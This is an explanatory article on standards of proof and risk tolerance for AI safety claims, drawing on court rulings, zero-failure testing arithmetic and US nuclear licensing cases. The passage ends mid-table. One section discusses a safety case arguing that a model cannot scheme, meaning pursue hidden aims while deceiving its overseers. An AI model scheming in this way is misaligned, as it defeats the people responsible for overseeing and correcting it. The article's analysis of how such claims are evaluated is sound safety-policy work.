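# Standards of proof for AI safety demonstrations

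## What is a standard of proof for a safety claim?

The standard of proof for a safety claim is how convincing the evidence must be before someone accepts the claim. Suppose a company tells a regulator that its new AI model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. It hands over its test results and a report from outside biologists who tried to get dangerous advice out of the model and mostly failed. The regulator cannot wait to see whether the company is right, so it has to decide now whether this evidence is convincing enough.

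Regulators of reactors, medicines and pesticides have judged safety claims for decades, each using its own wording for the standard of proof. Lawmakers have started to write comparable duties for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Most of the vocabulary comes from the courtroom, and some of it is poorly suited to safety claims.

### Four questions in one decision

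"Is the model safe enough?" sounds like one question, but a regulator has to answer four.

Applying a standard of proof requires knowing what the company claims. A claim that a model "will not help anyone" with weapons could mean that the model knows nothing useful about them, or that it knows a great deal and refuses to share it. The claim also depends on the decision at hand. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a company called RobotCorp, whose managers must decide whether to fund more work on a coding agent. The claim there is only that someone could make a good case for deployment later, once certain controls and test results exist, which is much easier to support than a claim that the agent is safe to deploy today.

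The burden of proof is the rule that determines which party loses if the evidence is not good enough. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it to evenly balanced evidence in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, a claimant won when the evidence for and against a disability claim was equal. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner, had won black lung benefits partly because of that rule. The Court held the rule unlawful because, under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, the party that asks an agency for an order carries the burden unless another statute provides otherwise, and the party with the burden loses a tie. By default, then, a company applying for a licence to release its model would lose a tie with the regulator, but if the model were already on sale and the regulator wanted an order to withdraw it,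 the regulator would lose on the same evidence.

The standard of proof comes third, and people often confuse it with the burden of proof. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an economic analysis of court rules, acknowledges that the line between them is blurry. They are hard to separate because a company that must prove its claim only to a very low standard has hardly any burden.

The fourth question is about risk tolerance, the greatest level or probability of harm that the regulator will accept.

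### The ladder of legal standards

American courts use three main standards of proof, which Chief Justice Burger (1979) explained in *Addington v. Texas* as ways of dividing the risk of a mistake. In an ordinary dispute over money, a wrong verdict is about equally bad whichever side it favors, so the plaintiff needs only a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal trial, society takes on nearly all the risk by requiring the prosecution to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. "Clear and convincing evidence" is an intermediate standard that courts use in fraud cases, for example, where a defendant stands to lose a reputation as well as money.

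None of the three has an official percentage. Judge Jack Weinstein, of the federal trial court for the Eastern District of New York, suggested some in *United States v. Fatico* (1978). *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state courts, who were asked for percentages at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

| Standard | Typical use | One judge's figure, 1978 | Mean answer of 124 judges |
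|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Private disputes over money | Just over 50% | 54.4% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Fraud, ending parental rights | Above 70% | 73.4% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 95% or more | 90.1% |

Individual judges' answers varied more than the averages suggest. When Weinstein polled the ten judges of his district, their figures for proof beyond a reasonable doubt ranged from 76% to 95%, and one judge declined to give a number. Another put "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence at 90% and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 85%, although the first is supposed to be the lower standard.

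Each percentage implies a view about which mistakes are worse. Write *p* for the probability that a claim is true, and suppose that accepting a false claim is *k* times as bad as rejecting a true one. Accepting the claim then has an expected loss of *k*(1 − *p*), and rejecting it has an expected loss of *p*. Accepting has the lower expected loss only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the preponderance standard. Weinstein read an 80% standard as a preference for four errors against the government over one against the defendant, which matches the formula for *k* = 4. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, so *k* = 10 and the threshold is about 91%.

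By this reasoning, a regulator who thought clearing a dangerous model was 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one would need to be 99% sure a model was harmless before clearing it. The formula doesn't determine that ratio, so the regulator would have to choose it some other way.

### Why a forecast fits the ladder less well

Courts developed these standards to judge things that have already happened. In a passage that Weinstein quotes, Justice John Harlan described a court as forming a belief about "the facts of some earlier event". A robbery, for example, either happened or didn't, and somebody may have seen it. The company's claim about biological weapons is a prediction about what a very large number of strangers will be able to do with the model next year, perhaps with software that nobody has written yet.

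*Addington* is useful here because the main dispute was about a forecast. Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was ill and did not contest the state's account of his assaults and threats. He disputed only that he was probably dangerous. Burger doubted that a state could ever prove such a prediction beyond a reasonable doubt. He wrote that the criminal standard works because it addresses "specific, knowable facts", whereas a psychiatrist interprets facts and gives an opinion that another psychiatrist may not share. But a bare preponderance was too weak for a decision that took away a man's liberty, so the Court chose the middle standard.

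An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position, agreeing with the company about every test score but disagreeing about what the scores imply. In some ways the regulator would be worse off, because psychiatrists have at least seen many patients. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's): "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." They conclude that estimating the probability of that risk is not meaningful at all. That seems too strong for the weapons claim, because testers can check today whether the model's laboratory advice is correct. Only the step from correct advice to an actual attack lacks a track record.

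Burger was also reassured that doctors and relatives keep watching a committed patient and can get a mistake reversed. A company can similarly monitor a model that runs only on its own servers and reverse a mistaken release, but it cannot recall a model whose files thousands of people have downloaded.

Graduated standards of proof still work for forecasts, as *Addington* shows, but the highest standard may be unattainable for reasons that have little to do with the degree of danger.

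### Two points at which proof is tested

The company first has to persuade the regulator. If the company then sues over a refusal, or a citizens' group sues over an approval, the regulator has to defend its finding in court. The judges usually ask whether the regulator applied the right legal rule and had enough evidence for a reasonable mind to accept the finding, rather than redoing the science themselves.

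A regulator can lose a case on the legal rule alone. In *Greenwich Collieries*, the appeal courts overturned awards to Ondecko and a dock worker's widow because the Labor Department's rule wrongly let claimants win when the evidence was evenly balanced. The courts did not need to dispute the department's reading of the medical evidence.

This second test changes what a sensible regulator wants from the first. Favourable test scores may satisfy officials who have spent months with the company's engineers, but a judge looking at those scores two years later would not learn from them why they justified the conclusion.

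### What a safety case looks like

Several industries handle this with a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe it as a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the biological weapons claim, a drastically shortened and invented one might read:

- Claim: over the next year, the model will give no meaningful help to anyone who uses it through the company's website to try to build a biological weapon.
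- Argument: the model lacks the skill that the difficult steps require, so it could not help much even if it tried.
- Evidence: the model scored below limits that outside biologists had set, on tests of each difficult step.
- Known weakness: the testers had three weeks, and a patient group with better prompts might get more out of the model than they did.

The second line is an inability argument, which infers safety from a lack of capability. Buhl and colleagues sketch a longer one that includes a margin for future improvement. They assume a year of progress in prompting and in the software around the model, plus some further training, and they require a new safety case once the real improvements exceed that margin. This is a sensible way to handle a forecast, since it specifies when the safety claim expires.

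Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics had complained that checking a plant against fixed design rules did not make its owner think through everything that could go wrong. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly otherwise, which places the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power and on the railways, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence.

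Specialists call the fourth line a defeater, meaning something that could undo the claim. They disagree about how much a defeater matters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while deceiving the people who oversee it. DeepMind had listed several defeaters and called them important, but it maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers answered that nobody can accept the remaining risk while defeaters remain unmitigated, and they wanted developers to state how confident they are in the main claim. The two sides disagreed about how convincing the safety case had to be. A safety case cannot settle that, because whoever makes the decision has to set the standard of proof.

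Some safety engineers think safety cases give false assurance, since an adequate one is very hard to write and to review properly. Buhl and colleagues report this criticism and admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Most practitioners believe they do, which is some evidence, but people who write safety cases for a living have a stake in the answer.

### Words or numbers

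A qualitative standard describes the required confidence in words and leaves a person to judge whether the evidence reaches it. US nuclear and medical-device regulators, for example, use the phrase "reasonable assurance", which has no fixed percentage. A quantitative standard names a probability or a confidence level. Under the 95/95 criterion, an engineer must show with at least 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes stay within a limit. A number can also appear inside the claim itself. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues limits the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more to one in ten million per year, but that limit doesn't specify how sure anyone must be that the model meets it.

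Some evidence suggests that expressing a standard of proof as a number changes what people decide. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a 1985 experiment in which Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave students in mock criminal trials different instructions. Changing the legal wording did not affect the verdicts, but students told to be 51%, 71% or 91% sure acquitted more often at the higher figures. Other mock-jury studies found that wording matters too, so the result is suggestive at best.

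Many judges dislike expressing a standard of proof as a number. Richard Posner accepted that probabilities help investors and scientists but doubted that they would help a jury, and another judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt a "search for fool's gold". The space shuttle *Challenger* is a more worrying example for safety regulation. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated its loss, complained that NASA had turned engineers' subjective judgements into numbers and ignored the historical record. The resulting risk estimates were far too low. A quantitative standard is only as good as the method that produces the number, and a badly estimated number can look more rigorous than an honest verbal judgement such as "probably".

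*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an analysis by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, of 20 organisations that report on how they manage AI risk. Most combined measurements with expert judgement, but few published their full methods, so an outsider would struggle to tell how much their conclusions depended on judgement.

### "Proof" or "evidence"

Participants in an early online argument about AI disagreed over the word "proof". In *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash (2023) objected to treating a model as safe unless outside evaluators found something dangerous, and wanted companies to prove safety instead. One reader preferred "burden of evidence", because they expected that in practice a company would report that it had spent a certain amount of effort attacking its own model and had found no problems, which they didn't consider proof. Another reader argued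 that requiring companies to prove safety beyond a reasonable doubt amounted to banning AI development, because nobody knew what such a proof would look like. Akash replied that calling for proof of safety was different from calling for a ban.

Proof in law has never meant certainty, though the second reader had a point about the top rung of the ladder. Weinstein observed that a court requiring 100% certainty would convict nobody, and a regulator requiring it would approve nothing. The first reader's substitute also has a drawback. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts, legal writers of the early twentieth century proposed "burden of evidence" as a name for the duty to come forward with some evidence, which is weaker than the duty to persuade. A company with only that weaker duty could meet it by filing its test results.

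*Affirmative safety* (2024) would require companies to "present evidence" that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. This duty looks stricter than the word "present" suggests, because a company whose evidence convinced nobody would presumably not have met it.

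## How does a standard of proof differ from a tolerance for risk?

A law could require companies to keep the risk from their models below an acceptable threshold, as *Affirmative safety* proposes. That threshold is the risk tolerance. The law would also have to specify how sure a regulator must be that the risk is below the threshold, which is the standard of proof. People who argue about whether a model is "safe enough" often confuse the two, and the easiest way to separate them is to give each its own number.

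### A rule with two numbers

Suppose the company with the biological weapons claim says that its model refuses to give dangerous laboratory advice. No model refuses every time, so the regulator counts each dangerous request that the model answers as a failure. The regulator accepts the claim if it is at least *c* confident that the failure rate is at most *r*, where *c* is the standard of proof and *r* is the risk tolerance. It might set *c* at 95% and *r* at 1 in 1,000.

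A rule that gives only *r* is incomplete. Two officials could agree that the failure rate is 80% likely to be below 1 in 1,000, and one could approve the model while the other rejected it, without either breaking the rule. A rule that gives only *c* is also incomplete, because a company told to be "95% sure that the model is safe" could decide that a model that refuses half the time counts as safe.

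IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts safety functions into levels by how often they fail when needed. Level 2, for example, covers failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, point out that the standard never explicitly addresses how confident an engineer must be that a system belongs in its level. One clause specifies 70% confidence for data on hardware failures, and examples elsewhere use 95% or more. Much of British nuclear regulation rests on the principle that a failure rate should be as low as reasonably practicable. Two of these three researchers had worked on a study that recommended a companion principle, that engineers should also be as confident as reasonably practicable in the rate they claim, but regulators had not adopted it by 2007. By contrast, when US drug regulators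 limited heart risk from new diabetes drugs, they specified both the maximum risk and the confidence required that a drug was below it.

### What each number costs

The regulator could test the refusal claim by sending the model *n* dangerous requests and insisting that it refuse all of them. If the failure rate is *r*, the model has a chance of 1 − *r* of passing each trial and, if the trials are independent, a chance of (1 − *r*)^*n* of passing them all. A model with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. So the regulator picks *n* large enough that

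(1 − *r*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *c*.

A clean run then excludes a failure rate of *r* or more at confidence *c*. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this as a well-established technique with typical uses in mechanical and electrical engineering, and Wilks's method in nuclear engineering rests on the same arithmetic. The formula gives these numbers of trials:

| Failure rate to exclude | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
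|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Tightening the standard of proof takes far fewer extra trials than tightening the risk tolerance. Dividing *r* by ten multiplies the number of trials by ten, whereas dividing the remaining doubt, 1 − *c*, by ten adds only about 2.3/*r* trials, or 2,300 when *r* is 1 in 1,000. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence in the 1-in-1,000 limit takes 1,608 more trials, while moving to a 1-in-10,000 limit at 95% confidence takes 26,961 more.

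Testing soon becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. IEC 61508 includes a table of the failure-free trials or hours that each level would need, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the table is for information only, and the standard itself acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini look back after twenty years on their earlier paper, which had also examined arguments from backup systems and from good engineering practice. Each kind of evidence ran into limits as the requirements became stricter.

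By comparison, high confidence seems to require suspiciously few trials. A company that ran 29,956 clean trials could use the formula to claim that its doubt about the 1-in-1,000 limit was about one in ten trillion. Nobody should believe that figure, because the formula accounts only for the possibility that the sample of trials was unrepresentative by chance.

### What the formula assumes

The trials have to be representative. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that this means each test case must have the same chance of appearing in the test as in real use. Engineers can partly estimate from plant records which emergencies a reactor's shutdown system will face. Nobody has a comparable record of how people who want a biological weapon phrase their requests. If the testers write 2,995 requests in plain English and attackers hide theirs inside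 computer code, a test with no failures is little evidence of how often the system would fail against the attackers.

The trials also have to be independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Rewording the same few dozen questions to make 2,995 breaks this assumption. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) works out the extreme case, in which every trial has the same result as the one before. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 times then has almost a 99.99% chance of passing every trial, however many the testers run. That system would miss the target of one failure in 10,000 set for a backup safety system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

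Salako and Zhao also modelled an assessor who saw a 5% chance that successive results were positively correlated, and calculated the lowest confidence consistent with that suspicion. This lower bound rose at first as clean results came in, but then fell towards zero. On the most pessimistic reading, a long perfect record is better evidence of easy tests, or of a checker that misses failures, than of a reliable system. A less pessimistic assessor could stay confident for longer, but would need some reason to think the tests were hard enough.

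Companies can also weaken the test without cheating. They may tune a system to pass, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* allows for. They may also patch the fault after a failure and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the patch changed nothing. A model exactly at the 1-in-1,000 limit has about a 5% chance of passing 2,995 trials, so a company allowed 20 attempts has about a 64% chance of passing at least once, even if none of its patches work.

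### One number instead of two

An expected-risk rule merges the risk tolerance and the standard of proof into a single limit. The regulator lists the failure rates the model might have, weights each by its probability, and compares the average with the limit. The average is also the regulator's probability that the model will answer the next dangerous request.

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that a model's failure rate is 10% and a 98% chance that it is 0.01%. The expected failure rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.01%, or about 0.21%. The model passes the rule "95% confident that risk is below 0.1%", since the regulator is 98% confident of that. It fails the rule "expected risk below 0.1%", since its expected risk is about twice the limit. About 95% of that expected risk comes from the unlikely bad scenario.

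Good testing would almost certainly rule out that bad scenario. A model with a 10% failure rate would pass 100 independent, representative trials only about once in 38,000 attempts. If the regulator still gives the scenario a 2% chance after thousands of clean trials, it must doubt the trials themselves, perhaps because attackers might know a trick that the testers missed.

The rules can also disagree in the other direction. If there is a 10% chance that the failure rate is 0.2%, and otherwise it is 0.01%, the average is 0.029%, which passes the expected-risk rule. But the model fails the other rule, because the regulator is only 90% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

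Experts' judgements can have the same lopsided shape. Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve specialists to judge a safety system after a 20-minute presentation, and then again as they received more information and discussed it with each other. Three distrusted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 times, yet the average failure rate from their judgements was about 1 in 100.

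### Which rule suits catastrophic harm?

A confidence rule does not limit how high the failure rate could be if the claim is wrong. In the 2% example, the bad scenario could have a failure rate of 100% instead of 10% and the model would still pass. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate the largest risk that such a rule allows. Suppose an expert believes that the failure rate is below *y*, with doubt *x*. In the worst case, the rate is *y* if the expert is right and 100% if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next trial is (1 − *x*)*y* + *x*, which equals *x* + *y* − *xy*. With 95% confidence in a limit of 0.1%, that chance is about 5.1%, or 51 times the limit.

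The expected risk is therefore sure to stay within a limit only if the doubt is smaller than the limit. To guarantee an expected failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an expert who claimed a rate of 1 in 10,000 would need 99.91% confidence in that claim. To guarantee 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues thought real experts were unlikely ever to claim that much confidence, or to be believed if they did. In practice, assessors often claim less than their evidence suggests. At Sizewell B, assessors had doubts about how engineers had developed the main protection system's software, so they weakened its claimed reliability by a factor of ten.

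An expected-risk rule does count the bad scenario, but someone has to assign it a probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* why that probability is so hard to estimate. When an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the result is the chance given that the calculation is sound. The full chance also includes the probability that the calculation is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case. When a flaw is far more likely than the calculated disaster, the calculation provides very little information about the full chance.

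Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability of such a disaster below one in 10^40. If there is even one chance in a billion that the physicists made a serious mistake, nearly all the risk depends on what would happen if they had.

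Critics worry that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since anyone can describe a big enough disaster and claim it has some tiny probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the objection barely applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". It also argues that rough, contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. The engineers who worried about *Challenger*, it points out, had no large statistical trials either.

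For catastrophic harm, expected risk is the better target because it weights the bad scenario by how bad it is. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they compare average risk estimates with their safety goals. But the method is easy to abuse. Lowering the 2% in the example to 0.5% brings the expected risk down to about 0.06%, and the company passes without changing its model. A regulator that uses the rule should make the company defend that probability separately, rather than report only the average.

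### The case for letting costs set the standard

Costs can set the standard of proof directly, by the same reasoning that turns Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio into a threshold of about 91%. Let *b* be the benefit of approving a safe system, *h* the net harm of approving an unsafe one, and *q* the probability that the system is unsafe. A mistaken approval is then *h*/*b* times as bad as a mistaken refusal, so the regulator should approve only when

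*q* < *b*/(*b* + *h*).

If an unsafe system does 19 times as much harm as a safe one does good, the regulator should approve only when *q*, the probability that the system is unsafe, is below 5%. A 95% standard of proof makes sense at that ratio, but it is too weak if the ratio is higher and too strong if it is lower.

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave an early version of the argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner wanted far more confidence that a drug did not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic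 bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the question at all.

Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom *Inductive Risk* quotes, thinks that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error when they decide how much proof to require. On the opposing view, scientific inference should be free of such values, so a scientist should report how probable a hypothesis is and let society decide whether to act on it. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which again requires a value judgement. His reply seems only partly right, because a scientist can report a rough probability with its uncertainties and let someone else decide what to do. A regulator has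 to make that decision itself, by approving the system or refusing it.

*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) argues that a legal standard of proof should depend on the harm a wrong approval would do and the benefit a wrong refusal would lose. A doctor might recommend vitamins on a small chance that they would help, but would want near certainty before recommending a dangerous cancer treatment. Kaplow says a licensing examiner should likewise be surer about someone who will drive hazardous cargo than about someone applying for an ordinary licence. He adds that high stakes do not by themselves justify a high standard, because the threshold stays the same if the potential harms and benefits grow in proportion. A more powerful AI model might do more harm, but if it would also do proportionately more good, the threshold would not change.

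The formula requires the probability that the system is unsafe, which a test result alone doesn't provide. Suppose every safe system passes a test, and so do 5% of unsafe ones. If half of the systems submitted are unsafe, one that passes has about a 5% chance of being unsafe. If nine in ten are unsafe, that chance is about 31%. Kaplow accepts that using such background rates is controversial in law, but thinks that ignoring them in licensing would do real damage.

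### The case for keeping them apart

*Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* disputes Kaplow's proposal. It defends the existing practice, in which judges and juries compare how plausible the two sides' accounts are, and argues that this fits better with the rest of the law, which already determines who is liable and who is entitled to what. A similar objection applies to licensing. A legislature that sets a risk tolerance has already weighed harm against benefit. If officials weigh them again when deciding how much evidence to demand, they count a popular product's benefits twice.

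Merging the two choices also hides the reasons for a decision. If a safe model would do four times as much good as an unsafe one would do harm, the cost formula would approve a model that was 79% likely to be unsafe. Someone reading the approval could not tell whether the regulator thought the model was probably safe or probably unsafe but worth the risk. With two separate numbers, the public can object that a 1 in 1,000 risk is too high, and a scientist can object that the tests do not support 95% confidence that the risk is that low.

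Kaplow himself offers another reason for a standard that ignores the consequences of the particular case. He suggests that proof beyond a reasonable doubt may owe more to fear of governments abusing their power than to weighing consequences. An official who can adjust the standard whenever the expected benefits change can also lower it to favour friends or raise it to punish opponents.

Kaplow is right, though, that many licensing bodies already weigh harm against benefit, and a standard of proof that ignored the consequences of error would treat drugs and belt buckles alike. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgements. A legislature can do this by choosing *c* openly and in advance for a whole class of products. It could then decide, before knowing who would apply, to require more confidence in tanker drivers than in car drivers.

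## What does "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" require of a reactor?

Section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the nuclear regulator to find that running a reactor "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Section 103(d) forbids any licence that would be "inimical" to that health and safety. The Act doesn't define either expression, and Congress didn't give the regulator a confidence level or a maximum risk.

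The phrase "reasonable assurance" comes from the regulator's own rules. 10 CFR 50.35 lets a company start building once there is reasonable assurance that the plant can run at its site "without undue risk", and 10 CFR 50.57 requires reasonable assurance that the finished plant can operate without endangering the public. In *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976), the D.C. Circuit explained that the regulator has consistently read the statute's demand for adequate protection as a demand for reasonable assurance that the protection is present. If both were numbers, adequate protection would be the risk tolerance and reasonable assurance would be the standard of proof. Since neither is a number, officials have to decide what both phrases require, partly through detailed rules and partly through judgement about the particular plant.

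### From application to licence

A company that wants to run a reactor files an application describing the plant and how it would behave in an accident. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compare the application with detailed technical rules. These rules turn "adequate protection" into things an engineer can measure, such as the thickness of a steel wall. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, reviews the application separately.

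The Commission presumes that a plant complying with its rules is safe enough. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (2007), on the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, calls compliance "a touchstone" for reasonable assurance and leaves the rest to technical judgement in each case. Because of this presumption, the staff don't have to argue about safety from first principles every time, but compliance is no evidence about a danger the rules don't cover.

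Anyone whose interests the licence may affect can ask for a hearing before a three-member licensing board. An opponent has to identify a specific dispute with the application and support it with facts or expert opinion. Opponents cannot use the hearing to attack the rules or the staff's review. At Oyster Creek, opponents cited an audit in which the Commission's inspector general had found weaknesses in how the staff reported their reviews. In *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), the Third Circuit accepted the Commission's answer that the hearing concerned the application and not the quality of the staff's work.

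Under 10 CFR 2.325 the applicant carries the burden of proof at the hearing, and the standard is a preponderance of the evidence. But the opponent must first produce enough evidence to make a plausible case, and failing to meet this "burden of evidence" can settle an issue. The Oyster Creek opponents pointed out that a trough for catching leaked water had deteriorated before, and argued that AmerGen, the plant's operator, should have to prove that it would not deteriorate again. The Commission ruled that they had not shown enough to require an answer. A previous operator had repaired the trough, but the ruling still seems harsh, since a part's past failure is usually some evidence about its future.

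### Permission to build before the proof is complete

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. Fast breeders, then a relatively new type, produce more nuclear fuel than they consume. The advisory committee's report was at best noncommittal about whether the reactor would be safe. The Atomic Energy Commission issued a provisional construction permit that August anyway, but required the company to show that the final design was safe before running the reactor.

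Three labour unions objected to the permit, but after months of hearings the Commission kept it in force. It found reasonable assurance, "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at the site without undue risk. It said it would require a higher degree of assurance before licensing operation. It also conceded that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material.

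A federal appeals court set the permit aside because, in its view, the Commission had to be as sure of safety before construction as before operation. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), with two justices dissenting. Justice William Brennan noted that the Commission's rule described the safety finding required for construction more tentatively than the one required for operation, and that an applicant for a construction permit did not yet have all the technical information. Reactor technology was also changing so fast that engineers might solve a problem while building the plant.

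Justice William Douglas thought this ignored how officials behave. Once a company has spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. Brennan replied that the company had accepted the risk of losing its money, and that both it and the government conceded that the Commission could not legally consider the investment. But that legal ban does not remove the pressure that Douglas expected to sway officials.

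The majority's position fits Kaplow's reasoning about the consequences of licensing errors. A lower standard of proof makes sense for a construction permit because a reactor without fuel cannot irradiate anyone, so a mistaken permit mostly wastes money. But this works only if the regulator is willing to refuse permission to operate later. In this case it granted an operating licence, and in 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. The accident did not release a significant amount of radioactivity, so supporters and opponents of the permit could both claim that it proved them right.

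### A fault under the foundations

In 1971 the Virginia Electric and Power Company received permits to build two reactors at North Anna, in central Virginia. The company was digging the foundations and applying to build two more reactors when geologists concluded that a fracture in the rock was a fault. The Commission ordered the company to show why work should not stop, and held a twelve-day hearing that produced 2,593 pages of testimony.

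The siting rules asked whether the fault was "capable", a term that the Commission had invented to avoid scientists' arguments about which faults are "active". A fault was capable if it met any of three tests:

- It had moved at or near the surface at least once in the past 35,000 years, or repeatedly in the past 500,000.
- Instruments had recorded earthquakes large enough for people to feel and linked them directly to the fault.
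- Its structure connected it to another capable fault, so that movement on one would probably bring movement on the other.

The best evidence was saprolite, a soft, crumbly material that forms when rock decomposes in place. A layer of it 80 to 100 feet deep covered the bedrock, and the fault ran up through it. Any movement since the saprolite formed would have damaged it, and examination under a microscope found no damage. Even on the most cautious estimate of how fast saprolite forms, the fault had not moved for more than 500,000 years. Crystals in cracks that cut across the fault gave a second estimate. They were at least 250 million years old, and the fault had to be older than the cracks. A soil study suggested at least a million years without movement, although the licensing board considered it the least reliable of the three methods. One geologist, testifying for the local environmental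 group that opposed the plant, was not convinced by the saprolite, but he based his opinion on studies in Vermont, which has no saprolite.

The group argued that reasonable assurance required the company to prove "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the fault was not capable. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that rules forbidding "undue risk" allow some risk, and that the Commission would have said so if it had meant to adopt the criminal standard. The court also thought that standard was too great a burden because earthquake science is imprecise, much as Chief Justice Burger had doubts about requiring it for psychiatric predictions.

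The ruling does not establish what reasonable assurance means. The licensing board had equated it with "a clear preponderance of the evidence", and an appeal board had found it unnecessary to choose a standard. The court agreed with the appeal board that the saprolite study satisfied any standard, and said that the company had met even the criminal one. North Anna is therefore a poor test of how much doubt reasonable assurance allows, because the court thought the evidence left hardly any doubt.

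The group also feared that a new lake beside the plant might reactivate the fault. Investigators found twelve documented cases worldwide of a reservoir setting off earthquakes, and in all of them the activity began within a year of filling. The United States had 28,000 reservoirs that had filled without incident, and the lake at North Anna had been seismically quiet for three years. The Commission accepted that the risk was "vanishingly small" but still required the company to install instruments to detect any change, which could show that the finding of safety was wrong.

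### Is reasonable assurance the same as 95% confidence?

The case that came closest to putting a number on reasonable assurance concerned corrosion at the Oyster Creek reactor. A steel shell about 100 feet tall, shaped like an upside-down light bulb, surrounds the reactor to contain radioactive material if a cooling pipe breaks. In the 1980s the operator discovered that water had leaked into a bed of sand around the outside of the shell and that the wet sand had corroded the steel. The worst area had lost about 0.35 inch of its original 1.154-inch thickness. The operator removed the sand and covered the steel with three layers of epoxy.

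In 2005 AmerGen applied to run the plant for another twenty years. Six citizens' groups, including Grandmothers, Mothers and More for Energy Safety, opposed the renewal. The application included no ultrasonic measurements of the steel in the damaged region. After the groups petitioned for a hearing, AmerGen promised to take one set of measurements. It later increased this to a set every ten years, and eventually to a set every four years.

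The board divided the groups' main objection into seven parts and allowed only one to go forward, the claim that AmerGen planned to measure the shell too rarely. It rejected complaints about where AmerGen would measure and how thick the steel had to be, mainly because the groups could have raised them earlier. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board then answered the remaining question with some simple arithmetic:

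| Quantity | Inches |
|---|---|
| Average thickness needed to meet the limit against buckling | 0.736 |
| Lowest average thickness in the measured areas | 0.800 |
| Margin | 0.064 |
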